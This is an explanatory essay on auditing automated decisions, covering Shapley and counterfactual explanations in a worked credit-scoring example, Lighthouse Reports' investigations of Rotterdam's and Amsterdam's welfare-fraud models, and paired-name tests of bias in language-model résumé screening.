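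Three features can be arranged in six orders. Low income comes before high debt in three of them and after it in the other three, so its value is the average of −20 and −70, which is −45. The value for high debt is the average of −60 and −10, which is −35. A short history lowers the score by 40 points in every order, so its value is −40. The three values add up to −120, the full gap between the applicant's score and the reference score.

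Shapley proved that this is the only division with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, features with identical effects get equal shares, a feature that never has an effect gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each. These properties make the division consistent, but none of them involves the pass mark.

| Problem | Shapley value | Score if the applicant corrects only this | Decision |
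|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | −45 | 630 | Approval |
| Short history | −40 | 600 | Refusal |
| High debt | −35 | 620 | Approval |

Credit history ranks second among the reasons, but it is the only one whose correction would not have reversed the refusal. If the lender's notice listed two reasons, it would name income and history. The applicant might then spend years building up a credit history, apply again and score 600, which is still too low, although paying off her debt would have been enough. Correcting debt removes its separate deduction of 10 and the whole combined deduction of 50, but debt's Shapley value includes only half of the combined deduction.

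### Choosing the reference input

The result also depends on which group the applicant is compared with. Under the commentary on Regulation B, the lender may compare her points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The lender then names the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. The commentary also permits other methods that give substantially similar results.

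These methods assume that each factor has its own points. When it does, the Shapley value of a factor is exactly the applicant's points on it minus the reference group's average, so SHAP reproduces whichever of the two methods matches the chosen group. The commentary gives no rule for a deduction that two factors share, such as the 50 points in the example. Shapley values extend the comparison to such cases, with these results for the same applicant:

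| Reference input | Income | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with none of the problems (680) | −45 | −35 | −40 |
| An applicant whose only problem is low income (660) | 0 | −60 | −40 |
| All applicants, if every combination of problems is equally common (average 632.5) | −28.75 | −23.75 | −20 |
| Applicants just above the pass mark, half scoring 620 and half 630 | −35 | −30 | 0 |

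Debt moves from last place to first when the reference is someone who also has a low income. A lender could choose a reference to avoid giving an embarrassing reason, so an auditor has to ask for the reference input along with the attribution.

Credit history gets 0 when the reference is people who barely passed, because everyone in this example who scored 620 or 630 also had a short history. For this applicant, that reference gives the same answer as correcting each problem separately, but it does not always do so. If the pass mark were 625 and the group contained equal numbers of people who scored 630 and 640, debt would get −17.5, even though correcting debt alone would leave the applicant at 620, still a refusal.

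When the reference is a group, the lender also has to decide how to fill in the features outside *S*. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) describe two common choices in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. Conditional averaging, which they call "observational", uses only people who share the applicant's values on the features in *S*. Interventional averaging draws the other features from the whole group, whether or not they fit the applicant's values. It is easier to calculate, and the most widely used SHAP software relies on it.

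The choice between interventional and conditional averaging can determine whether the notice is lawful. Suppose a score subtracts 20 points for low income and uses nothing else. Half of all applicants have a low income, and they all live in one ZIP code where nobody else lives. A low-income applicant scores 10 points below average. Interventional averaging assigns all 10 points to income. Conditional averaging assigns five to income and five to the ZIP code, because each fully predicts the other. Regulation B allows the notice to name only factors that the system actually scored, so it cannot name the ZIP code.

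Interventional averaging has a different weakness. To find the effect of the ZIP code, it tests the model on high-income people who live there, and no such people exist. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest company can exploit this by building a model that recognises artificial inputs and gives harmless answers to them while discriminating against real people. Conditional averaging uses inputs closer to real applicants and can reveal that a ZIP code carries information about income, which may be useful in a study of discrimination. Interventional averaging is better for listing what the model used, provided the auditor also tests the model on real cases.

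### Which change would have been enough

A counterfactual explanation starts from the decision instead of the score. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed that companies give such explanations to the people affected. In the notation of Günther and colleagues, the task is to find the change *v* that

minimises ‖v‖ subject to c(x₀ + v) ≠ c(x₀)

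where x₀ is the applicant's input, c is the decision and ‖v‖ is the size of the change. To compare changes in different features, someone has to choose a unit of size. Suppose the applicant needs to earn $600 more a month to escape the low-income deduction, or to owe $1,500 less to escape the one for debt. In dollars, the income change is smaller. Wachter and colleagues instead divide each change by the feature's typical spread among people in the data. If that spread is $800 for income and $5,000 for debt, the income change measures 0.75 and the debt change 0.3, so the explanation will name debt.

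*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions Made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) avoids this comparison. It defines an explanation as a set of features where changing all of them changes the decision, but changing only some of them does not. The second condition makes the set "irreducible". The refused applicant has two such explanations, income alone and debt alone. Changing income and history together also reverses the refusal, but that set is not irreducible, because changing income is enough. A short history therefore appears in no explanation of this refusal, although it has the second-largest Shapley value.

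Changing the pass mark changes the explanations but not Shapley values measured against a fixed reference. If the lender required 640 points, correcting one problem would not be enough but correcting any two would, so there would be three explanations, two of which include history. For this reason, Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that importance weights cannot show whether a feature influenced a decision.

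The Shapley value for history correctly measures how much a short history contributes to the gap between 680 and 560, which a lender that sets interest rates from the score may need to know. But a refused applicant usually wants to know what would have got her the loan. Regulation B requires the "principal" reasons, which could mean the main contributors to the gap or the factors that would have changed the decision. A lender can reduce the risk of misleading her by correcting each listed factor in turn, running the model again, and noting in the file whether the decision changes.

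The auditor has to choose which features to change and to what values. An auditor who suspects discrimination would change sex or race, but a loan applicant needs to know which changes she can make herself.

### Advice that a person cannot follow

An explanation can accurately identify the smallest change that would have reversed a refusal, yet that change may be impossible for the applicant. For example, a model might have approved her if she were ten years older or had opened her first account in 2010. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), by Ustun, Spangher and Liu, presents a method that searches only among changes a person can make, such as paying down a balance, and leaves features such as age fixed. If the method finds none that would reverse the refusal, the applicant cannot obtain credit under that model through any effort of her own.

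Features also depend on one another. An applicant who takes a better-paid job to raise her income resets her length of employment to zero, and many lenders score that too. Karimi and colleagues therefore argued in work on "algorithmic recourse" that advice should recommend actions and account for everything those actions change. Such advice requires a causal model of the applicant's finances, which a lender rarely has and an auditor would find hard to verify.

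An applicant may need two years to lengthen her credit history, and by then the lender may have changed its model or pass mark. Regulation B does not require the lender to give advice or to honour advice it gave earlier, so the lender can lawfully cite "length of credit history" in its notice even if a longer history would not have helped her.

### Why explanation methods disagree

Two other attribution methods are common, and the credit example shows how they can rank features differently. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, makes many altered copies of the input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation.

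The analyst has to decide how much a copy's similarity to the applicant affects its weight. If LIME gives nearly all the weight to copies with one problem corrected, it will attribute a loss of 70 points to income, 60 to debt and 40 to history. If it weights all eight combinations of problems equally, it will attribute 45 to income, 40 to history and 35 to debt. The weighting therefore changes whether debt or history ranks second, even though the model and the applicant stay the same.

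Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, are designed for models whose output changes smoothly. The method moves in a straight line from a reference input to the real one, measures the output's gradient for each feature at each point, and adds up the effects. If each problem in the example could be present to any degree between zero and one, the path from an applicant with no problems would give the same values as SHAP: −45 for income, −35 for debt and −40 for history. The gradient at the applicant's own position would give −70 for income, −60 for debt and −40 for history.

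Krishna and colleagues examined how often explanation methods disagree in practice in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed data scientists about how they compare explanations, and used the answers to develop measures such as how many top features two methods share and whether both methods rank those features in the same order. They then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners commonly settled disagreements by rules of thumb, such as relying on a method they already preferred.

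The methods can disagree without any of them being faulty. In the credit example, each ranking is correct for a different comparison. But a lender with several respectable methods available can pick the one that gives the reasons it prefers. Günther and colleagues cite 2024 work by Sharma and colleagues showing that a developer can build a model together with explanations that always look harmless. An auditor should therefore find out when the lender chose its method, because a choice recorded before the decision is harder to tailor to a particular applicant.

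### What attributions cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), by Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, deals with a problem that remains even if everyone agrees on one method. The paper covers methods that are "complete", meaning that the shares add up to the gap between the output and the reference, and "linear", meaning that the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a moderately varied class of models such as neural networks, using these attributions to infer how a model behaves may be no better than guessing at random. One task they consider is working out which change would help a refused person.

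A second lender might also start from 680 but subtract 45 for low income, 35 for high debt and 40 for a short history, with no extra deduction for any combination. The applicant again scores 560, and her Shapley values are again −45, −35 and −40. But correcting income alone gives 605, correcting debt alone gives 595, and correcting history alone gives 600, all of which are refusals. The score and the attributions are the same at both lenders, so nobody could tell from them that one correction is enough at the first lender but not at the second.

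The theorem shows that attributions can fail for some models in the class, but not how often they fail for real credit scores. Bilodeau and colleagues propose a remedy in which the auditor first defines the question, then evaluates the model repeatedly on inputs that bear directly on it. An auditor with black-box access to the right version of the model can run a counterfactual test to find out whether paying off debt would have helped. Such a test is usually more reliable than an attribution and takes less computation.

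Günther and colleagues cite two other theoretical results from the same period that link the difficulty to the complexity of the model. Hill and colleagues (2024) found that explanations become more uncertain as the boundary between approval and refusal becomes more irregular. Fokkema and colleagues (2023) proved that attributions meant to guide people toward a better outcome become easier to manipulate as that boundary becomes more complex.

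### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues ask what an explanation adds for an applicant who already knows the decision. They start with every model the lender might be using, given what she knows about it. Her score rules out the models that would have given her a different score. The explanation should rule out more models; if it doesn't, it is "trivial". An explanation that only repeats the score is accurate but trivial.

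Ruling out a few models is not enough, because the rest may still allow almost any behaviour. The paper therefore measures the variety of the remaining models by their Rademacher complexity. To calculate it, one takes a sample of inputs, labels each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and sees how closely the best-fitting model in the set can match the labels, averaged over many tosses and samples. A set that can match any random pattern contains models that do nearly anything. An explanation is informative if

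R(models that fit the score and the explanation) < R(models that fit the score)

where R is the Rademacher complexity.

Decision trees show the difference between a non-trivial explanation and an informative one. A tree gives the same output to everyone within a region and jumps at the border, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An applicant who learns that her gradient is zero can rule out trees with a border exactly at her position, so the explanation is non-trivial. It is not informative, because she learns nothing else about where the borders are or what happens beyond them.

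Gradients and counterfactual explanations are not informative if the applicant knows only that the model is differentiable, meaning that its output has no jumps or sharp corners. SHAP and Anchors are not informative if she knows only that the model is a decision tree of any size. For gradients, the proof takes any model that fits the score and alters it in a tiny area around the applicant so that it also matches the explanation. The altered model behaves as before on everyone else in the sample, so the models that remain possible after the explanation can fit random labels as well as those that were possible before it.

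Günther and colleagues show that an explanation can become informative if the lender discloses something about the model. SHAP and Anchors are informative for shallow decision trees, which have few successive splits. Gradients are informative when the model's slope and curvature are both small. Counterfactual explanations are informative if there is a known limit on how fast the model's output can change.

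Suppose a lender guarantees that a $100 change in monthly income never changes its score by more than five points. It tells an applicant that she would have scored 620 with a monthly income of $2,500. She can conclude that anyone with otherwise the same data and a monthly income between $2,300 and $2,700 would score at least 610 and pass. Without the guarantee, she could not infer from the explanation what she would score with an income of $2,501.

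The lender can instead state that an attribution holds for everyone in a specified region around the applicant, not just at her exact position. Günther and colleagues prove that this makes gradient explanations informative too. An outsider can also contradict such a claim with other cases from the region, although the earlier results of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show how many cases this can take when the region is small.

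The authors conclude that explanations at a single point are "meaningless" unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability, and they doubt that current methods would satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. This conclusion is too strong for decision-level audits. An applicant who learns that she would have passed with $1,500 less debt knows something true and useful about her refusal, even if she learns nothing about the rest of the model. The paper's definition of an informative explanation measures knowledge of the whole model, which a person contesting one decision may not need. The definition is also lenient, because it counts any reduction in complexity, however small, so an auditor can learn very little from an explanation that meets it.

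The result matters most when someone applies an explanation to a new situation. The counterfactual explanation holds if the applicant pays off $1,500 and nothing else in her file changes. But if her income has also fallen by $50 when she reapplies, the explanation doesn't guarantee that the model will approve her unless the model is known to be smooth.

### The case for models that need no explanation

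Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that organisations should use models people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or scores with a few separate deductions. A separate explanation of a complex model must differ from the model in some cases, since otherwise it could replace the model. A person refused credit cannot tell whether hers is one of those cases.

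Rudin also rejects the assumption that readable models are less accurate. She argues that for tables of data with meaningful features, many different models usually predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. In her best-known example, a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use. Chen, Rudin and colleagues later reported a similar result for credit, with a readable model they built in 2018 on home-loan data from FICO, the credit score company. It was nearly as accurate as black-box models.

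Günther and colleagues prove that explanations are most informative where the model is already simple, which supports part of this argument. The example of the fictional lender also supports it, because a reader can see from the four deductions, but not from the Shapley values, that paying off debt would have been enough.

A defender of complex models can reply that Rudin's main objection applies to approximations of a model, while a counterfactual test uses the model itself. The auditor changes the applicant's debt and runs the lender's own model again, so there is no second model whose output could differ from it. Accuracy also has to be measured case by case. Where a complex model predicts repayment better, replacing it with a simpler one would make decisions easier to explain, but the lender would refuse some people who would have repaid, or lend to more people who will default.

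The reply works best for a single refusal that an auditor can rerun. It is less useful to the applicant, who has the notice but no access to the model, and it does not help anyone who needs to predict how the model will treat the next person. For ordinary consumer loans, where the data is a table with familiar features, Rudin's position is that the lender has to show that a complex model is more accurate than the best readable one. A lender with a readable model still has to decide which reasons to put in the notice. When two factors share a deduction, as low income and high debt do here, the lender can name the combination as the reason.

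## Rotterdam's welfare-fraud scores: examining the data behind a decision

Attributions and counterfactual tests show how a model used someone's data, but not whether that use was justified. To find out, an auditor has to examine the cases the model learned from. Outsiders can rarely do this, but Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, and the magazine WIRED obtained a model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate, along with most of its training data. They published their findings in March 2023.

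### The system and what the reporters obtained

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* explains that the model, which the city built with the consulting firm Accenture, took 315 inputs about each of them, including age, sex, language skills and neighbourhood, and produced a risk score between 0 and 1. The model was a gradient boosting machine made up of 500 decision trees. In each tree, the answers to up to nine yes-or-no questions about a person led to a value, and the model combined the values from all the trees into one score. Training added the trees one at a time, with each new tree correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones.

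The city ranked all recipients by score and referred the top tenth, 3,000 people, for investigation, but it investigated about 1,000 to 1,500 a year. Some only had to hand over documents, while others had investigators in their homes, reportedly looking through laundry and counting toothbrushes. The algorithm only selected people for investigation, and city staff decided what happened next, although Feathers writes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the city used it to deny people benefits.

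Fifty-four of the inputs came from caseworkers' opinions, according to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center. The software turned any written comment into a 1 and a blank field into a 0, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect on the score as "shows desire to achieve results".

Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) recounts how reporters sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries. Rotterdam was the only city willing to share its code. It also supplied the list of inputs, its performance evaluations, its handbook for data scientists and, when it faced possible court action, the model itself. The city refused, for privacy reasons, to release the training data and sent charts of each input instead. The file also contained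 the data behind the charts, row by row and without names, and the city later confirmed that it had included this data by mistake.

The reporters still lacked the fraud labels, which record whether investigators found an irregularity in each case. They also did not know why the city had investigated each person. So they could find out whom the model scored highly, but not whether those scores were correct.

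### The people in the training data

The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. Lighthouse Reports first compared their ages with public figures on welfare recipients. People under 27 made up 6.93 per cent of recipients, so a representative dataset of this size would have included about 880 of them, but this one included 52.

Even a random sample of 52 cases gives only a rough estimate for a group. If half of the 52 had an irregularity, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share among all recipients under 27 would run from about 36 to 64 per cent. With 880 cases and the same share, it would run from about 47 to 53 per cent.

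Decision trees handle such a gap badly. If a tree splits people at age 27, the value for the younger group is based on at most 52 people, and on fewer once the tree also splits on children or housing. If its lowest age split is at 32, a 22-year-old gets a value that the model learned mostly from people aged 27 to 32.

This gap matters more for age than it would for most inputs because the city's own evaluation ranked age as the most important feature, with nearly three times the impact of the next one. An error in how the model treats young people can therefore move them a long way up or down the list. The small sample of young people casts doubt on the scores of recipients under 27, but not on the whole effect of age. Lighthouse tested ages at ten-year intervals and found that scores fell as age rose, and the part of this pattern that concerns older recipients is based on thousands of cases.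 The Pulitzer Center article therefore goes too far in concluding that the model associated youth with fraud on the basis of a uselessly small sample.

The next step is to check the labels. About half of the training cases were labelled irregular, compared with about 21 per cent of people whom the city had selected at random for investigation. The label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud.

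A model trained on such data gives scores that are too high to read as probabilities. If both the irregular and the regular cases were typical of their kind, an auditor could correct a score *s* by adjusting the odds:

corrected odds = [s / (1 − s)] × [0.21 / 0.79]

A score of 0.50 would then mean a 21 per cent chance of an irregularity, and a score of 0.56 about 25 per cent. The correction lowers every score but keeps everyone in the same order. Since Rotterdam selected people by rank, the excess of irregular cases would not by itself have changed whom it investigated.

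The order does change if the cases are not typical, and whether they are typical depends on how the city found them. Some came from random checks, some from anonymous tips, and some from themed investigations of a whole category of people, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

Combining random checks with checks prompted by tips can create selection bias even if no investigator discriminates. Suppose 20 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women have an irregularity. The city checks 1,000 men at random and finds 200 cases. It checks 1,000 women after tips and finds 500 cases. A model trained on these 2,000 people will score women higher, although irregularities are equally common among men and women.

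A themed investigation can make a small group represent a large one in the data. If most of the 52 young people had come from a check on young men in one neighbourhood, the model would have applied what it learned about them to all young recipients. Nobody outside the city can tell whether this happened, because Annemarie de Rotte, Rotterdam's director of income, declined to give details of how the city selected the people in the data.

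The model could also reinforce its own errors. Rotterdam retrained it every year on data that included cases the model had selected. When investigators check one group more often because of a model's scores, they record more irregularities there, while similar irregularities in other groups go unrecorded. In 2023 an independent committee convened by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit advised cities to break this loop by combining profiling with random samples and selection by experts (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, 2023). The committee considered age an acceptable basis for selection, but not sex, low literacy or number of children.

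### Two definitions of equal treatment

Lighthouse used two tests of whether the model treated groups equally. The first is simple statistical parity, which requires the model to rate the same share of each group as high risk:

P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

Here *d* = 1 means that a person's score is above the high-risk threshold, and *G* is the person's group, such as 1 for women and 0 for men. Lighthouse set the threshold so that 10 per cent of the people in the training data scored above it. If 17 per cent of parents score above it, parents are over-represented by a factor of 1.7.

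Parents may score higher because of parenthood itself or because they differ from other people in other ways. Controlled statistical parity compares people who share all their other characteristics, *C*:

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

Hardly any two real people match on hundreds of inputs, so Lighthouse created matching records. It made two copies of the training data, recorded everyone as a man in the first and as a woman in the second, and ran the model on both. Each person received two scores that could differ only because of the sex field. This counterfactual test, applied to 12,707 people, measures how the model uses that field, not the broader effects of being a woman on someone's life.

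Some inputs cannot change alone. For example, a person the data lists as a parent must have at least one child. The reporters found more than 130 such rules in the code and data, so they changed the linked inputs together.

| Feature | Simple comparison of real people | Same people with only this feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch language requirement | People who had not passed were almost twice as likely to be high risk | More than 1.5 times as likely, compared with having passed 720 days earlier |
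| Age | Scores fell with age | Scores fell with age; the average ranged from 0.45 to 0.559 |
| Parenthood | Parents over-represented by a factor of almost 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09 with one child |
| Sex | Women's average score about 0.01 higher | Almost 0.02 higher |

Most of the gap for parents came from characteristics that often accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. For sex, other characteristics partly offset the effect. Suppose the model adds 0.02 to a woman's score and subtracts 0.05 from the score of anyone who speaks good Dutch. If 70 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men speak good Dutch, the language deduction lowers women's average by 0.035 and men's by 0.025. Comparing the averages would then show a gap of only 0.01, while the two-copy experiment would show the full 0.02.

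Lighthouse also ran the tests on synthetic data, which described artificial people generated to resemble the real ones. In the simple comparison, the model was slightly more likely to rate men as high risk. But with everything else held fixed, being a woman clearly raised the score. An auditor who ran only the simple test on that data would have misjudged how the model used sex.

The controlled test can also miss unequal treatment of ethnic groups. Rotterdam's inputs did not include ethnicity or place of birth, so an auditor has no such field to change, and the model would automatically pass a controlled test for ethnicity even if it treated ethnic groups differently through other inputs. About 20 of the inputs concerned language. When Lighthouse changed the measures of Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be rated high risk as people with good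 Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people as high risk by language as indirect discrimination on the basis of origin.

One language field used numerical codes for 265 languages. About half the people had the code 0, and they were over-represented in the high-risk group. The city did not know what the code meant, so it could not have explained the entry to them.

### From one feature to one person

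A feature's average effect can differ greatly from its effect on a particular person. Because the later tests in each tree depend on the results of earlier ones, being male can raise one person's score and lower another's. The reporters therefore also invented profiles of recipients and changed several features in turn.

One profile in the Pulitzer Center article starts with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and turns him into "Sara", a single mother with money problems. A higher number on the list means a higher risk, and the highest-risk tenth begins at about number 27,000.

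| Change, in this order | Places moved | New place |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 16,815 |
| Female instead of male | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

The change in sex moves Sara furthest, but only the last and smallest change, to her bills, puts her in the top tenth. A different order could make another feature the last one, so this does not show that her bills caused the referral and her sex did not. Her places in the ranking are also estimates, because the reporters did not have the city's real list. They generated 30,000 scores from a normal distribution, using the average and spread that the city had given them.

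Lighthouse gave everyone in the training data the same profile, one profile at a time, and counted how many scored above the threshold. Mothers with money problems were almost three times as likely to score above it as men with the opposite characteristics. When the mother was 28 years old, more than 28 per cent scored above the threshold, compared with 10 per cent in the original data. The share was more than 16 per cent for a young migrant man with poor Dutch who shared a home in Delfshaven, a district where most residents have a migrant background. For a migrant mother, the share was more than 26 per cent, over five times the figure for a single Dutch man.

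### How far the tests can be trusted

Changing one feature for everybody creates some unlikely or impossible people. The rules about linked inputs rule out a parent with no children, but they still allow a recipient over 60 with a small child, or a 20-year-old who has lived at one address for 30 years. The training data contained few or no such cases, so the model's scores for them may reveal little about how it scores real recipients. The problem is worst for youth, because nearly every "young" person in the experiment was an older recipient whose age had been changed. A more reliable test would change the feature only for people for whom the new value is plausible, and report how many people that leaves.

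The synthetic data guards against a different problem, that a model may behave unusually on the records it was trained on. Lighthouse found mostly similar results on the synthetic and training data. But the program that generated the artificial people was trained on the same data, so it could not supply the missing young recipients. It also didn't reproduce every relationship between the inputs.

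The threshold also came from the training data, where scores tended to be higher than among all recipients. When Lighthouse replaced it with an estimate of the real cutoff, the share of migrant-mother profiles above it rose from 26 per cent to nearly 50 per cent. Other thresholds gave broadly the same pattern of who scored higher, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their exact size.

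The missing labels are the most serious limitation. Statistical parity ignores whether irregularities are more common in one group than another. If 30 per cent of one group and 15 per cent of another had irregularities, a model that flagged exactly those cases would violate statistical parity. With the labels, Lighthouse could have checked how often the model wrongly flagged women and men. Those results might still have reflected past investigators' choices, so a random sample would have been the best basis for the test.

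Because the investigation lacks error rates, one can fairly object that its simple comparisons do not prove the model unfair. The objection is weaker against the two-copy experiment, which proves that the model raised people's scores because the file listed them as women. Tamilla Abdul-Aliyeva of Amnesty International argues that using such a characteristic to select people is discrimination even when it does not raise their scores. On this view, an auditor can identify discrimination without knowing how often women break the rules.

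### The city's response

Rotterdam accepted that the model was biased and said its own tests had led it to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. It also came to regard the language inputs as an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, while pointing out that some Dutch-born residents have low literacy too. The city never ran the test for over-represented groups included in the model's code, although de Rotte said the city ran similar tests.

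*Gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city's own court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had already warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and produce biased results. It also found that recipients could not clearly see how the algorithm had contributed to their selection.

The city still defended the model's usefulness. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the city's privacy assessment of a planned replacement, states that investigations based on the model in 2018–2021 led to more terminated benefits and repayment demands than random or themed investigations. An earlier internal evaluation had found the model 50 per cent better than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, looked at the model's performance curve and called it "essentially random guessing". If a random check finds 21 irregularities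 per 100 people, a model that is 50 per cent better finds about 32, which is a real improvement but still means that most of the people investigated have done nothing wrong.

The city planned to train the replacement only on people it had investigated at random, which would remove the bias from tips and themes. It would exclude any input whose correlation with a protected characteristic was 0.3 or more. The make-up of the people selected would also have to match that of all recipients, so if 40 per cent of recipients were women, 40 per cent of those selected should be too.

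A model trained on random cases can still learn patterns that fail on new people, so Gemeente Rotterdam is wrong to claim that such a model is "by definition" more effective than random selection. The correlation limit checks inputs one at a time, so it can miss inputs that each reveal little about someone's origin but may reveal a lot together. The requirement to mirror all recipients is a useful second check because it applies to the model's results.

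### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam set out to avoid these faults with a model called Smart Check, which flagged new welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* for its Amsterdam investigation describes the model as an "explainable boosting machine", a type designed to show people how each feature affects the score. Smart Check used 15 features and left out sex, nationality and age. The city would investigate applications that scored above 0.56.

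The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city admitted that the labels depended partly on subjective judgement.

Lighthouse could examine errors by group this time. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and returned the totals. The reporters had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. The figures for the original model show how much the verdict depends on the measure:

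| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not deserve investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and better on the last. The percentages imply that the city labelled about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applications in this data as deserving investigation, compared with 47 per cent of Dutch ones. When these shares differ, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise every kind of error. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that needless investigations would burden each group equally.

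The city then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had deserved investigation and more to those who had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. The gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared, but the gap in the last measure widened, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Before the pilot, the city had stated in its public Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged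 applications better than staff did.

The model processed nearly 1,600 applications in the live pilot in mid-2023, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias also reversed, making it more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

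The training data probably led to the extra investigations. Inflated scores do little harm when a city selects people by rank, as Rotterdam did. But Amsterdam used a fixed threshold, so inflated scores pushed more people over it. Lighthouse Reports considers the threshold too low and says that raising it could easily have solved this problem.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting had worked on applications from 2021 and 2022, and applicants may have changed since then. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a difference of about 22 per cent. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 15 per cent of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag both sexes. A longer pilot could have settled the matter, and some of the project's staff wanted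 another 12 months. But it would have subjected more real applicants to needless investigations.

Amsterdam ended the Smart Check project in November 2023 and returned to screening by caseworkers, which the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, objected that ending it also meant choosing a biased process. The city promised a report on caseworker bias, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

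## Résumé screening by language models: changing one detail and asking again

Reporters in Rotterdam could change a person's recorded sex by editing one field in a table. A résumé usually has no field for sex or race, but the applicant's name often suggests both. An auditor tests whether a language model responds to such signals by giving it the same résumé under two names and comparing the answers.

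Courts are now dealing with the same question. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose AI screening software nearly all Fortune 500 companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

### A test borrowed from economics

Economists developed the paired test to detect discrimination by human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, some under names common among White Americans and some under names common among Black Americans. Résumés with White names received 50 per cent more callbacks. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found that the callback rate was roughly two percentage points higher for White names. Researchers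 can run a stricter version of the test on a language model because they can submit the same résumé under two different names, whereas a human recruiter would notice the duplicate.

The first studies of language models reached different results. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested several models on applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district. The models favoured women and minority applicants, according to the summary in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026). Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found disparities that mostly favoured White and male names. Both results can be correct, because Wilson and Caliskan studied software that ranks résumés by how closely they match a job description.

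### Adding a real employer to the prompt

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that a model can seem unbiased only because the test is too simple. They gave models 111 real IT résumés, varied the name and pronouns, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. With a short prompt, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than two percentage points in all four open models they tested.

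The researchers then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Whenever the realistic details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps between women and men were generally smaller.

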